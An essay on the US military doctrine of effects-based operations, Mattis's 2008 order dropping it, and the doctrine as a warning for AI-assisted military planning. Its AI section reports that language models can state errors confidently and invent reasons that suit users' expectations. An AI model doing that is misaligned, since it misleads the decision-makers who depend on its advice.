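# Effects-Based Operations as a Warning for AI-Enabled Military Planning

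## What were effects-based operations?

Effects-based operations (EBO) was a US military doctrine of the 1990s and 2000s. Planners started from the change they wanted in an enemy's system or behaviour and worked back to the actions they predicted would cause it. In August 2008, General James Mattis ordered US Joint Forces Command (JFCOM), the headquarters he led, which developed joint concepts and training, to drop the doctrine. He argued that nobody can accurately predict how complex human systems will react. Armed forces now want AI to help with similar predictions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has completed a programme called *Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios*, which aimed to help commanders work out an adversary's objectives.

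### From an air plan to a joint doctrine

The doctrine grew out of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Colonel John Warden, who headed the Checkmate planning cell in the Pentagon, held that a few vital "centers of gravity" keep an enemy together as a system, and that an attacker should strike those first. David Deptula, then a lieutenant colonel, took this thinking to Riyadh as the principal planner of the coalition's air attacks. He recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) that his first attack plan had a column labelled "effects". He wanted Iraqi forces to be unable to operate, whether or not they were destroyed. Some Iraqi power plants, for instance, shut down to avoid attack, which a planner would have counted as a success under this approach because the power was off, even without any wreckage. Coalition aircraft also struck about 150 sets of targets on the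 first day, instead of wearing down the defences and reaching the valuable targets later, so that the Iraqis would have no time to adjust.

Joint Forces Command got its name in 1999, along with a charter to lead the "transformation" of the armed forces, and it adopted EBO enthusiastically. Its main addition was operational net assessment (ONA), a process for building and updating a shared body of knowledge about an adversary. Planners were to use this knowledge to predict effects. US Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004), a pamphlet explaining the process to writers of joint doctrine, traces it to a wargame in 2000. Large experiments followed, up to Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined live and simulated forces. The command's own report on that exercise found "very strong potential" in ONA, and in December 2003 a senior Pentagon committee,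 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, endorsed it. The Secretary of Defense had meanwhile told each regional command to set up a standing headquarters by fiscal year 2005, and building ONAs was to be one of that headquarters' main jobs.

### Kinds of effect

The argument over EBO is largely about which effects a planner can foresee, so the terms for different kinds of effect matter. The US *Joint Forces Command Glossary* defines a direct effect as the immediate result of an action, with no intermediate step. Direct effects are usually easy to recognise, as when a bomb hits a radar and the radar stops working. An indirect effect happens through an intermediate step. Military writers also call effects second-order or third-order, depending on how many steps lie between the action and the effect. These effects tend to arrive late and may be hard to recognise.

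Indirect effects cascade when they spread through one system and into others. In the glossary's example, destroying a central headquarters disrupts numerous tactical units far below it. Effects can also accumulate. The loss of one missile site matters little, but the loss of many gives the other side air superiority. Some effects are collateral, as when an attack on a communications facility disrupts civilian air traffic control.

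JFCOM counted changes in behaviour as effects, along with physical damage. Its pamphlet defined the doctrine in terms of actions that change a system's state to pursue a policy goal. That system included the enemy's leaders and society as well as its army and railways.

### The Joint Forces Command method

The work began when a regional commander named a "focus area", which could be a country, a region or a possible conflict. Ideally this happened long before any crisis. Staff then built the baseline ONA for that area, which could take up to a year. The result was a database with web portals that let planners in different places work from the same information.

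Analysts filled the database using system-of-systems analysis (SoSA). They divided the adversary into political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information (PMESII) systems and mapped these as nodes and links. A node is a person, place or physical thing at a junction of a system, and a link is a physical, functional or behavioural relationship. Rick Wilson and Bob Kuth, who worked on ONA at the command, described two steps in the Joint Center for Lessons Learned's *Standing Joint Force Headquarters* (2004). Analysts first studied each system by itself and identified its nodes. They then looked for dependencies between systems, hoping to find leverage points, which are nodes through which pressure on one system would spread to several. The work required economists, sociologists, engineers and regional experts, and Wilson and Kuth thought the usual intelligence specialisms were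 unsuited to it.

The next step was to choose the desired effects, which planners phrased as things the enemy does or does not do. In the pamphlet's fictional example, a traditional plan might set the objective of keeping the Straits of Hondo open to shipping. An effects-based plan would instead specify that "Red", the enemy, does not prevent shipping from passing. Since that is too broad to plan against, staff would break it down into narrower effects: Red does not attack ships by air, does not attack them by sea, and does not mine the straits.

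Planners then matched actions to nodes. In the mining problem, the obvious nodes are the ports and airfields from which Red could lay mines, and the obvious actions are military. The leaders of Red and its neighbours are also nodes, because mines would hurt Red's own trade and that of neutral countries, and diplomatic or economic pressure on those leaders might prevent the mining. For each pairing, the analysts recorded the likely secondary and unintended effects and the resources required. In a crisis, the staff could use these ready-made chains to assemble courses of action, the candidate plans they compare before the commander chooses one.

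The last step was assessment, which JFCOM called possibly the most challenging part of EBO. The staff had to establish that the enemy had changed course, not just that a bomb had hit its target. The pamphlet raises the question of how a commander would know that Red had decided against mining the straits, but doesn't answer it, and the glossary describes measures of effectiveness as "most often subjective indicators". The staff added what they learned to the ONA and began planning again. For this to work in a crisis, Wilson and Kuth wrote, analysts had to update their picture at least as fast as the adversary could adapt.

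### A strike on the power grid

In effects-based operations, planners start with the effect they want and work backwards to the actions that should produce it. Suppose they want an enemy government to give in. They reason that its leaders will give in if they lose control of their forces, that the leaders will lose control if their command posts lose communications, that the posts will lose communications if the electricity grid fails, and that the grid will fail if aircraft destroy certain substations. The planners then send aircraft to strike those substations.

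The early links are engineering problems. Someone with a good map of the network can calculate which substations are essential to the grid and how long repairs will take, and after the strike a satellite can show whether the lights went out. The link from the grid to the command posts is harder to assess, because the posts may have generators, buried cables or couriers, and an enemy who expects the attack will have prepared. But these are still questions about equipment, and better intelligence would resolve most of them.

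The last link differs from the others because it depends on what a few people believe and fear, and on what they expect the attacker to do next. Leaders who cannot reach their troops may ask for terms. But they may also have told their field commanders to fight on regardless, or they may believe they would be killed if they surrendered, or find that the blackout has rallied the public behind them. A map of the grid does not help predict which of these will happen, and the strike itself may change the leaders' beliefs, fears and expectations.

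Proponents of EBO knew that human systems were harder to analyse than physical ones. Wilson and Kuth reported that tools for analysing physical systems such as power grids were well within reach, while social, political and religious systems "remain a challenge" for the Pentagon and industry. In 2002 the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program (CCRP) had published a book in favour of the doctrine, Edward Smith's *Effects Based Operations*. Smith wrote that human thinking involves so many variables that "we cannot reliably trace a cause and effect chain" from one action to one reaction. He advised planners to think in broad kinds of effect, such as shock or attrition. Yet the ONA database recorded physical and human links in the same format, so an entry linking an airfield to an air attack looked much like one linking a president to a change of mind.

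### The Air Force version and the JFCOM version

For Deptula and his colleagues, EBO was mainly a way of choosing targets. *Operationalizing Effects-Based Operations (An EBO Methodology Based on Joint Doctrine)* (Williams and Kendall, 2004) describes how it might fit into the ordinary procedure for planning air operations. In the oldest approach, planners list the enemy's assets and destroy them. In a later one, they derive each task from a higher objective. The effects-based approach adds a "causal linkage", a stated reason for thinking that an action will produce the intended effect. Planners must also write down the reaction they expect, the signs that would show the plan was failing, and the unintended effects that might follow. The cautionary example was the war over Kosovo, where NATO aircraft destroyed bridges across the Danube to hinder the Serbian army and also cut off river trade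 for Hungary and Bulgaria, which had supported the campaign.

JFCOM wanted to plan whole campaigns, using diplomacy, information and economic pressure alongside force. Its version of effects-based operations had a dedicated headquarters staff, a database and a new kind of document, the "effects tasking order", which it tested as a replacement for the traditional operations order. By December 2005, SoSA had reached the draft of the main manual for joint planning. Vego (2006) complained in *Campaign Phasing and the New Joint Publication 5-0* that its use there made the older concept of the centre of gravity "essentially useless".

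Deptula disowned the result as "too prescriptive and over-engineered". He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a JFCOM staff dominated by ground officers turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps. The magazine adds that the command added ONA and SoSA over Air Force objections. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* also argues that the original concepts changed along the way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force doctrine accepts that planners cannot reliably predict long-term consequences and leaves the choice of weapons to the lowest appropriate level.

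The Air Force and JFCOM versions of effects-based operations differed in scope and planning machinery, but airmen have an interest in making the difference look clearer than it was. Williams and Kendall, writing for the Air Force's Air Combat Command, disclaimed "mathematical certainty" but still wanted planners to see the world through the adversary's eyes and predict how he would act. An air planner who picks a target to change a government's mind depends on the last link of the causal chain, just as a JFCOM planner does.

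### Attempts to compute effects

ONA's database stored links that analysts had drawn by judgement. Critics and defenders have both described ONA as computer modelling, which overstates what it was. US Joint Forces Command listed tools that could help people understand cause and effect as still necessary, and called their arrival in the near term "problematic".

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme with U.S. Joint Forces Command (JFCOM) that became known as COMPOEX, short for Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcomes Experimentation. Users drew diagrams of a country's power networks, economy and infrastructure, and the software turned these into linked simulations. It first projected what would happen without intervention, such as stagnant growth and rising corruption, and then ran the same simulation with the planners' actions included.

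*An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments with planning software from 2006 and 2007. In the first, a control team working by hand identified between 10 and 44 potential unfavourable effects of a plan, depending on the scenario, while teams with the software identified up to 313 significant effects. The two counts measure slightly different things, and the evaluators did not judge the quality of the plans. The fourth experiment ran alongside the planning for a real operation. Outside experts disagreed about what was causing the conflict, so the team modelled both views and tested its plans against each. With the software, 25 planners examined more than 400 actions in under ten days, while a comparable staff without it took over two months to examine 150.

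These are gains in speed and breadth. None of the reported results compares a forecast with what later happened in the country concerned, so they provide little evidence about whether COMPOEX could predict outcomes. Users rated the models clearly higher for exploring possibilities than for predicting outcomes, for which the average score was neutral.

Other tools of the period tried to predict something narrower, the enemy's next move in battle. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, which took a brigade commander's outline plan and filled in up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. Nine officers graded plans without knowing their origin. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of ten and those of human staffs 4.4, an insignificant difference. CADET's plans appeared to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead, but Kott and Ownby call this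 "largely an illusion". The software applied stock rules, such as adding an artillery strike wherever enemy guns were in range, and could not reason about deception, emotion or confusion in the enemy's chain of command. In 2004 DARPA started another programme, RAID, to get closer to real anticipation. The Naval Research Laboratory also drew up requirements for a set of models to forecast the effects of diplomatic, information, military and economic actions, though it described operations of this kind as having "unpredictable effects and interactions".

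The people who built such models came to recommend limited use of them. *The Role of PMESII Modeling in a Continuous Cycle of Anticipation* (Kott and Morse, 2016) describes a 2009 US government study that used COMPOEX and several similar tools to plan ten years of help for a friendly country threatened by insurgency. Teams played the intervening nations, the insurgents and the population, and the models estimated the results of their moves. A panel of experts then decided what would happen, and could overrule the models. Kott and Morse urge "great caution" because the models are incomplete and hard to validate. They recommend a method from control engineering, in which planners plan far ahead, act for a short time, observe the results, and model again. In their example, planners look 18 months ahead but revise the plan every three months, so a bad forecast guides the operation for three months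 instead of 18.

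## Why did General Mattis order Joint Forces Command to abandon the doctrine, and was he right?

Mattis already opposed effects-based operations (EBO) when he took command of JFCOM in November 2007. In 2005 Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, sent Army and Marine leaders an e-mail dismissing EBO as the worst of several "vacuous slogans". Mattis, who then headed the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, replied that he disagreed with nothing in it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 14 August 2008 he sent the JFCOM staff a two-page memorandum with five pages of guidance attached.

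### The order

In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008), Mattis told his staff to stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of EBO and two related JFCOM methods, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. The ban took effect immediately and covered the command's training, doctrine work and support for officers' education. It applied only within JFCOM. Mattis had no authority over joint doctrine, so he told his command to use the word "effects" as the two main joint manuals, on operations and on planning, used it. He wanted later editions of those manuals to follow his guidance. The covering memorandum, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008), exempts NATO's "effects-based approach" because it differed from the American one and centred on cooperation across government.

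The guidance lists nine objections, which Mattis credits to the Army, the Marine Corps and "other observers". In his notes, he traces them to a 2007 Army doctrine memorandum and slides from a 2005 Marine Corps conference. Four are about knowledge: EBO assumes a predictability that nobody can achieve, cannot anticipate how leaders and societies will react, requires more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can obtain, and discounts passion, imagination and willpower. The other five are about command: EBO is over-engineered, moves decisions up to headquarters, puts the staff in charge instead of the commander, fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction, and uses confusing vocabulary.

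Mattis wanted a return to mission command, in which a commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Van Riper's *EBO: There Was No Baby in the Bathwater* (2009) gives an example. A commander orders a unit to seize a bridge and adds that the purpose is to stop the enemy from moving south. If the enemy then tries to cross by barge or at a nearby ford, the unit knows to block those routes too. Mattis thought forces should deal with surprise in this way, without "retreating into a need for more information".

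### Closed and complex systems

Mattis accepted effects-based thinking for what he called closed systems, such as power grids, roads and railways, where an attacker can measure what a strike has done. He rejected it for complex adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes as someone acts on them because their parts react to events and to one another. He considered war such a system because the enemy has free will.

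Van Riper made the same distinction based on how tightly the parts of a system are connected. An air-defence network or a railway has fixed, engineered connections that an attacker can find and cut. The connections in an economy or a social group are loose, often invisible and always changing, and the system may work as before even if it loses one.

Mattis therefore kept several things. He credited EBO with making planners examine the possible consequences of their actions, and with improving assessment, which had once meant little more than counting bomb damage. He also approved of four ideas that joint doctrine had retained:

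- studying a society's history, culture, economy and politics
- using mission analysis to work out and describe the commander's intent
- analysing nodes, where the purpose is targeting
- checking periodically whether operations are making progress towards their objectives

The distinction between closed and open systems is useful, but it applies better to particular questions about a system than to the system as a whole. A power grid is close to a closed system if the question is whether the lights will go out tonight, but whether they will still be out in a month depends on what the repair crews improvise. Davis (2001), in the RAND study *Effects-Based Operations*, called a system closed if it cannot effectively draw on outside resources to change, and separated systems that can adapt only in pre-programmed ways from those that adapt creatively. Most infrastructure in wartime has people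 working on it, so it lies somewhere in between.

Mattis also makes a broader but weaker argument. He reasons that because every operating environment has an infinite number of variables, it is "not scientifically possible" to predict the outcome of an action accurately. This would rule out too much, since a railway also has endless variables, yet planners can predict what happens to the trains when a bridge falls. A commander who gives a mission order is also making a prediction, if only that holding the bridge will keep the enemy north of the river. The better reason to doubt predictions is that the enemy chooses his response and may choose it to upset the attacker's plan.

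### Earlier warnings

Mattis took much of his argument from *Chaos versus Predictability* (Kelly and Kilcullen, 2004), an article in the Australian Army Journal. Kelly and Kilcullen doubted that anyone could apply a stimulus to a country's politics and reliably predict the response, or that the agencies of a democracy could even agree on a coherent set of stimuli.

One of Kelly and Kilcullen's examples is the Dardanelles campaign of 1915, which Winston Churchill hoped would knock Turkey out of the First World War. The fleet had to silence the Turkish forts, pass through the straits and bombard Constantinople. Turkey's leaders then had to lose heart, the Balkan states had to realign, and Austria-Hungary had to turn back to the Balkans and leave Germany isolated. If each of these six steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, the sequence would succeed about one time in four. The campaign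 failed at the start, for tactical reasons, so it never tested most of the chain. But they note that the landings made the Turks firmer allies of Germany.

Kelly and Kilcullen were milder than Mattis. They called the ideal behind EBO "highly attractive" and thought that armies should keep working towards it. They wrote that a systems approach "does not guarantee" that anyone can predict second- and third-order consequences, and Mattis, citing the passage, calls such prediction an "illusion". He also credits Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, with a sentence that Kelly and Kilcullen wrote, which describes even the first-order consequences of military action as "highly conjectural". If the first-order consequences of every attack were that uncertain, there would be no reason to make an exception for power grids.

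JFCOM had received a similar warning years before. Davis's study grew partly out of a project for the command, and he supported the EBO movement. But he listed ten major failures of intelligence and strategic judgement, from Pearl Harbor to Kosovo, and pointed out that people do not behave consistently even in circumstances that look the same. He wrote that war takes place in a complex adaptive system, where small events can have large results and the order of events can change the outcome. He concluded that commanders should rely more on adaptation than on prediction.

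### The wars Mattis cited

Mattis's main example is Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. He reports that several post-war assessments named over-reliance on EBO as a primary cause of Israel's poor performance, and cites the Israeli government's Winograd report, an article by Avi Kober and a US Army study by Matt Matthews. All his quotations about the war come from Matthews. According to the passages he quotes, supporters of EBO in the Israeli army came to believe that precision air attacks on critical military systems could completely immobilise an enemy, so Israel would need few or no ground forces. The new doctrine used terms that thousands of officers could not understand, and commanders received unclear instructions. Mattis adds that the army neglected campaign planning, combined-arms training and command relationships.

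This is good evidence against confusing language and against excessive faith in air power. It is weaker evidence about JFCOM's own method, since Mattis does not say the Israelis used ONA or SoSA. He says Israel did badly for "several reasons" but does not weigh them against one another. One reader of Small Wars Journal blamed Israel's civilian leaders instead.

The Israeli army had another new planning method, systemic operational design, which may have caused some of the confusion. Gregor, in *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations* (2010), describes it as a blend of systems theory, Soviet military thought and postmodern French philosophy, in which commanders define the problem through discussion. The US Army took it up as a rival to EBO. According to Gregor, many of the planning methods Mattis recommended in place of EBO grew out of the Army's experiments with systemic operational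 design.

Mattis says that precision attacks "alone" were ineffective against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Davis had earlier compared, in more detail, what the planners wanted from each set of targets with what they got, relying largely on the Gulf War Air Power Survey.

| Targets | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | Early control of the air | The network collapsed, though low-altitude guns and missiles remained; Iraq's air force did not fight and later fled to Iran |
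| Leadership and communications | Disrupt the government and isolate Saddam Hussein | The leadership survived, and communications shrank but continued; how far the attacks disrupted the government is unknown |
| Electricity and oil | Shut down the grid and cut fuel supplies, with little lasting damage | The grid shut down quickly, with some unintended damage; refining capacity fell by 94 per cent |
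| Railways and bridges | Cut supplies to the Kuwait theatre | Aircraft destroyed all the bridges, but the Iraqis found ways round |
| Weapons of mass destruction and Scud missiles | Destroy the weapons and the nuclear programme; prevent launches | Aircraft destroyed only some of the chemical weapons and barely delayed the nuclear programme; missile launches fell somewhat |
| Republican Guard and other ground forces | Halve the Guard's effectiveness before the ground attack | The Guard suffered much less than planned; front-line units lost half their strength or much of their morale |

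The grid and the leadership fit Mattis's distinction well. Planners could foresee a blackout but not what the bombing would do to Saddam's hold on power. Davis adds that the United States ended the war expecting Iraqis to overthrow him, and they did not. Other results fit the distinction less well. The nuclear programme was a physical target, but the attacks on it largely failed because American intelligence had not found most of it. The bombing helped cause the collapse of morale among front-line troops, which was a human effect. Results also depended on what the attacker knew and how directly the bombing affected the people concerned.

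Carpenter and Andrews, two Air Force colonels, replied in *Effects-based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009) that no country uses air power in isolation, so judging it "alone" is pointless. They have a point, since a four-day ground offensive followed 38 days of bombing and both contributed to the victory. But if nobody can separate the air campaign's share of the result, that also weakens their own claim that the war proved EBO.

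When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in the 1999 Kosovo war, almost all of its leaders expected Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to give in soon. He held out for weeks before conceding. Their misjudgment supports Mattis's view of prediction, but Milosevic's concession counts against Mattis's description of the bombing as ineffective. Davis doubts that anyone will ever know exactly why Milosevic gave in. The air campaign was becoming more effective, NATO was visibly preparing a ground invasion, Milosevic's political position was worsening, and he may have been exhausted.

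Carpenter and Andrews also claim Kosovo as a success for EBO. Davis, writing much closer to the event, reported that NATO used its long-range weapons inefficiently for most of the campaign, and that EBO's proponents were determined that leaders should learn from those mistakes. Because EBO's own supporters thought the campaign was badly run, it is weak evidence for the doctrine.

Mattis includes the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003 among his examples of precision attacks that failed alone. But ground forces invaded at almost the same time, so the campaign did not test air power alone. The occupation that followed gives him better evidence. Bill Moore, a Small Wars Journal contributor who had trained in EBO, argued that US forces had treated the insurgency like a power grid and tried to bring it down by killing or capturing its key members. He thought this achieved little compared with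 protecting the population. He was giving an opinion from experience and did not try to separate the effects of the two policies.

Mattis also refers to "mediocre results" in exercises but gives no data. JFCOM had reported much better results. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, it told Congress after a 2001 exercise that the results had corroborated EBO, and Van Riper complained that this was untrue. JFCOM was developing the concept, running the trials and reporting on them, so its favourable findings deserve some suspicion.

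### The defence of EBO

Defenders of EBO mostly agreed with Mattis about JFCOM's version but accused him of rejecting the original along with it. Carpenter and Andrews wrote that the command had ruined a useful idea by attaching ONA and SoSA to it and promising "unattainable predictability". They wanted each of the three concepts to "sink or swim on its own merits". They also quoted 2007 Air Force doctrine, which describes war as a clash of complex adaptive systems in which cause and effect are often hard to trace.

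Van Riper conceded much of this. He praised Warden and Deptula for making targeting officers think about whole systems, and called their approach "logical and productive". He directed most of his anger at JFCOM, whose 2003 paper on ONA had said that SoSA would force an adversary to "choose only options that we make available". Some of JFCOM's writers therefore did promise control over the enemy's choices, so the critics' picture of a mechanical, deterministic EBO was not the straw man Gregor called it.

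Appealing to the original idea is difficult, however, because it is unclear how cautious that idea was. Jeffrey Hukill, an analyst at the Air Force Research Institute, argued in Armed Forces Journal that EBO had never promised complete prediction, and quoted pages of doctrine to prove it. But he also wrote that Air Force doctrine did not explain EBO well until 2004, and the joint manuals not until 2006, more than a decade after the Gulf War. The cautious passages may record what the founders always meant, or they may be a response to criticism. A doctrine is also very hard to test if its supporters claim every success for it and blame every failure on poor practice, as Wilf Owen complained that EBO's supporters did. A reader quotes him calling EBO a "shape shifter" in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008).

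Defenders also suspected Mattis's motives. EBO implied a larger role for air power in a major war, which threatened the budgets and standing of the ground forces. Carpenter and Andrews wondered why an order about confusing concepts contained an attack on precision bombing. The suspicion is reasonable, given that the nine objections came from the Army and the Marines, but most of EBO's defenders were airmen with an interest of their own. The Air Force made no public reply at the time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the service was still recovering from the dismissal of its civilian head and its chief of staff that summer. Rivalry between the services may explain why Mattis acted, but it doesn't affect whether planners can predict how an enemy government will react.

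Carpenter and Andrews answered the objection about centralisation by arguing that a mission order is itself a small effects-based operation, since it states the result and leaves the method open. They blamed micromanagement on better communications and on commanders who fear the political cost of a mistake. Both causes would exist without EBO. But the objection still applies to JFCOM's method, because a year-long study, a central database and a large specialist staff tend to keep decisions at headquarters.

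The argument about language was partly a matter of taste. Carpenter and Andrews found that the word "effects" appeared nowhere in the 1995 edition of the joint planning manual, three times in the 2002 edition and 124 times in the latest, and they took this as a sign of acceptance. Van Riper thought the word had become a "mantra" that added nothing. He complained that the new manuals listed an effect, "defeated Red's attack", where an order would once have given the task, "defeat Red's attack". Worse, in his reading, the manuals had dropped the intent, which tells subordinates what the task is for.

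Gregor, who taught social science at the Army's staff college, raised a more practical objection. He wrote that social scientists cannot state laws of politics, but they can collect data over a long period and look for patterns in how people respond. ONA might have become a long-term record of this kind for military operations. In August 2009 the US commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, asked for more troops while admitting that his command still had to develop ways to measure whether its strategy was working. Gregor thought this left the president with little basis for a decision except trust in the general.

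Gregor was right that a commander's intuition is no substitute for evidence, but it is hard to blame Mattis's order for the gap in evidence. The order was a year old, applied to one headquarters in the United States, and kept periodic assessment. Gregor also admits that the early examples of system-of-systems analysis (SoSA) were "merely collections of facts".

*Effects-Based Operations* (Dick, 2010), a student paper from the Naval War College, blamed EBO's decline partly on programmers' failure to produce accurate prediction models, and expected better models to show its value. Mattis had already said that "no amount of technology or training" would make the reactions of complex systems accurately predictable. Van Riper supported him, writing that there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the universe, so no computer could follow every path that an action might take through an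 economy. That argument fails as it stands, because chess programs beat the best human players without examining every game. They can do so because the rules never change and both players can see the whole board, neither of which is true of war.

Dick proposed replacing EBO with "consequence identification", in which staffs list as many plausible good and bad results of a plan as they can, without having to predict which will happen. He used the 1989 US invasion of Panama as an example, arguing that planners who knew the country's history would have seen that removing its ruler, Manuel Noriega, could leave a power vacuum and disorder.

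Davis had shown how planners could go further and still allow for uncertainty. He considered a case in which the United States tries to stop an army invading an ally by using long-range weapons. Standard models assumed that the invaders would keep going until they had suffered very heavy losses. Davis instead treated their breaking point as a random variable that depended on things like morale and cohesion, and looked at the likely, best and worst outcomes. He found that concentrating fire on the front of the advancing columns was unlikely to do worse than the usual approach and might stop the invasion much sooner. A commander could therefore choose it without knowing when the enemy would break. But sending in ground troops early could mean losing them, and even a small chance of that might be enough to rule it out.

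Davis's method shows where Mattis's conclusion goes too far. A planner can make good use of a forecast that is often wrong, as long as the plan can survive the error. But the method depends on people's estimates of the worst case, which can also be wrong. Before the bombing of Kosovo, a panel of NATO officials might well have left a long war out of their range of possible outcomes.

Mattis was right to stop JFCOM from promoting ONA and SoSA as a way to predict and control an enemy's behaviour. The command had produced no good evidence that either could do this, and several confident forecasts about enemy leaders had failed in the wars he cited. He had much less reason to condemn effects-based thinking in general, and his own exceptions for targeting and assessment preserved much of it.

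### What survived in doctrine

The order removed the doctrine's name more thoroughly than its ideas. Van Riper, who welcomed the order, complained within months that the joint manuals still contained JFCOM's diagram of six overlapping systems joined by nodes and links, though the labels ONA and SoSA were gone. Mattis left in 2010 to lead US Central Command, and the Pentagon abolished JFCOM the following year.

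The Air Force kept the approach under a slightly different name. At the start of 2013 it was about to issue a new manual on operations and planning that endorsed an "effects-based approach to operations". Air & Space Forces Magazine found this essentially the same as the old Air Force position, without JFCOM's software. The manual described the approach as "a way of thinking" that did not commit a commander to any particular strategy and included attrition and annihilation among the options.

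Joint doctrine dropped EBO but kept the concept of effects. Michael Adams, an Air Force officer, writes in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, that planners now use effects to connect tasks with objectives and to watch for unintended consequences. Under the joint definition he cites, an effect is any physical or behavioural condition that an action or an earlier effect has produced in a system, so the term still covers both a radar that has stopped working and a government that has changed its mind.

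## How is the doctrine used as a warning about AI?

Writers who warn about AI in military planning rarely name effects-based operations (EBO). They make much the same case as Mattis, but base it on other precedents or on how the software works. Some of the doctrine's supporters connected it with automation. *Course of Action Analysis within an Effects-Based Operational Context* (Senglaub, 2001) describes work at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories on software to develop courses of action, and relates it to EBO. Dick later put his hopes in better prediction models. Mattis and Van Riper came closest to an explicit warning when they both denied that technology would solve the problem of prediction.

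More recent critics use other historical cases. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) compares the Pentagon's plans for an AI-assisted command network with two programmes that disappointed their backers. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in the early 1980s, cost a billion dollars over a decade and included AI to help naval commanders manage battles. The Army's Future Combat System, which followed in the late 1990s, promised soldiers that they would "see first, understand first, act first". *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts, and even accurate counts could not have measured the Viet Cong's determination.

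These precedents involve different failures. Reynolds's two programmes ran into technical obstacles, unrealistic schedules and shortages of money, and an optimist could argue that the technology is now ready. The body count was a poor measure that people also falsified, so honest reporting would have fixed part of the problem. EBO is a closer precedent for software that forecasts an enemy's behaviour, because Mattis objected to the forecasting itself as well as to the tools.

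### The argument in steps

The warning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Planners again model the enemy as a system and choose actions by the effects they expect on it.
2. The model again looks complete to the people who use it.
3. The enemy again adapts, in ways the model does not contain.
4. Planners' confidence in the predicted effects will therefore again exceed the accuracy of the predictions.

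Good evidence supports the first premise. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* quotes the US Air Force's 2025 manual on strategic attack, which treats a country's capacity for war as an interdependent system where "relatively small or localized inputs can yield desirable system-wide changes". The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for its command network, quoted by Reynolds, calls for the technical means to "perceive, understand, and predict the actions and intentions of adversaries". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, US combatant commands around the world have since adopted AI decision support systems, which help staffs understand a situation, choose targets, plan or predict.

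The second premise is the least secure because it is about how people react to software. Gallitelli's example is COA-GPT, an experimental system at the US Army's research laboratory that uses a large language model to draft courses of action. He says it has a "closed ontology", meaning that it assumes the position of every unit is known, gives each loss a fixed value, and leaves out friction and false information. A plan from such a system has no visible gaps. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) add in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that language models can state errors confidently and invent reasons that suit the user's expectations, and that such reasons make people more likely to accept bad advice. But officers do not always trust elaborate models. COMPOEX's users, for instance, were lukewarm about its predictions.

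Few people dispute that enemies adapt. The Air Force manual itself tells strategists to expect it, and Just Security describes its main example, the Allied bombing of ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in the Second World War. The raids did heavy damage, but production never collapsed because Germany had stockpiles, could buy bearings abroad and could redesign machines to need fewer of them. Germany's adaptation took place in an industrial system, a kind of system Mattis would have thought fairly predictable.

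Even if all three premises are true, the warning holds only if planners' confidence depends more on how the model looks than on how well it has predicted before. Planners could instead recognize that their model is incomplete and discount its forecasts accordingly. AI could also make forecasts more accurate and still leave planners overconfident, if their trust in the forecasts grew faster than the accuracy did.

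### The power grid with numbers

A large technical improvement can have a small effect on the result, as the invented probabilities below illustrate for the strike on the power grid. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous step succeeded. The second column assumes that AI makes the first two steps almost certain to succeed and does not change the others.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
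|---|---|---|
| Planners identify the right substations | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The grid fails | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The command posts lose communications | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The leadership gives in | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **All four steps succeed** | **0.09** | **0.12** |

Multiplying the figures gives the plan about a 9 per cent chance of success without AI and 12 per cent with it. A commander might well want that improvement of roughly a third, but the plan would still fail about seven times out of eight. Even if AI made the first three steps certain, the plan would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. Without AI, raising only the last figure from 0.2 to 0.4 would roughly double the chance of success, from 9 to 17 per cent, which is a bigger gain than perfecting the first two steps would bring.

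The staff sees a more encouraging result. The chance that the lights go out rises from 72 to 98 per cent, and satellites can confirm the outage within hours. After several such successes, planners may trust the whole method, including its predictions about the leadership, which they have hardly tested. If they estimate an 80 per cent chance that the leaders will give in when the real chance is 20 per cent, they will expect the AI-assisted plan to work 47 per cent of the time.

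The calculation is limited because it counts only one route to surrender, and leaders might give in for other reasons. AI could also improve the third step, for example by finding the command posts' generators and buried cables. The example depends most on the assumption that AI can do little about the last step, and critics give several reasons for believing this.

### Why forecasts about people are harder to improve

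Probasco and colleagues separate forecasts that rest on physical laws from forecasts of what people will do. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because physicists understand its flight and sensors can track it. Weather also follows physical laws, and meteorologists have plenty of data, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Opinions and intentions follow no such laws, and analysts can only infer them from what people say and do. Researchers have adequately validated few of the tactical or operational models that go beyond physics, though staffs still find these models useful for organising decisions and challenging assumptions.

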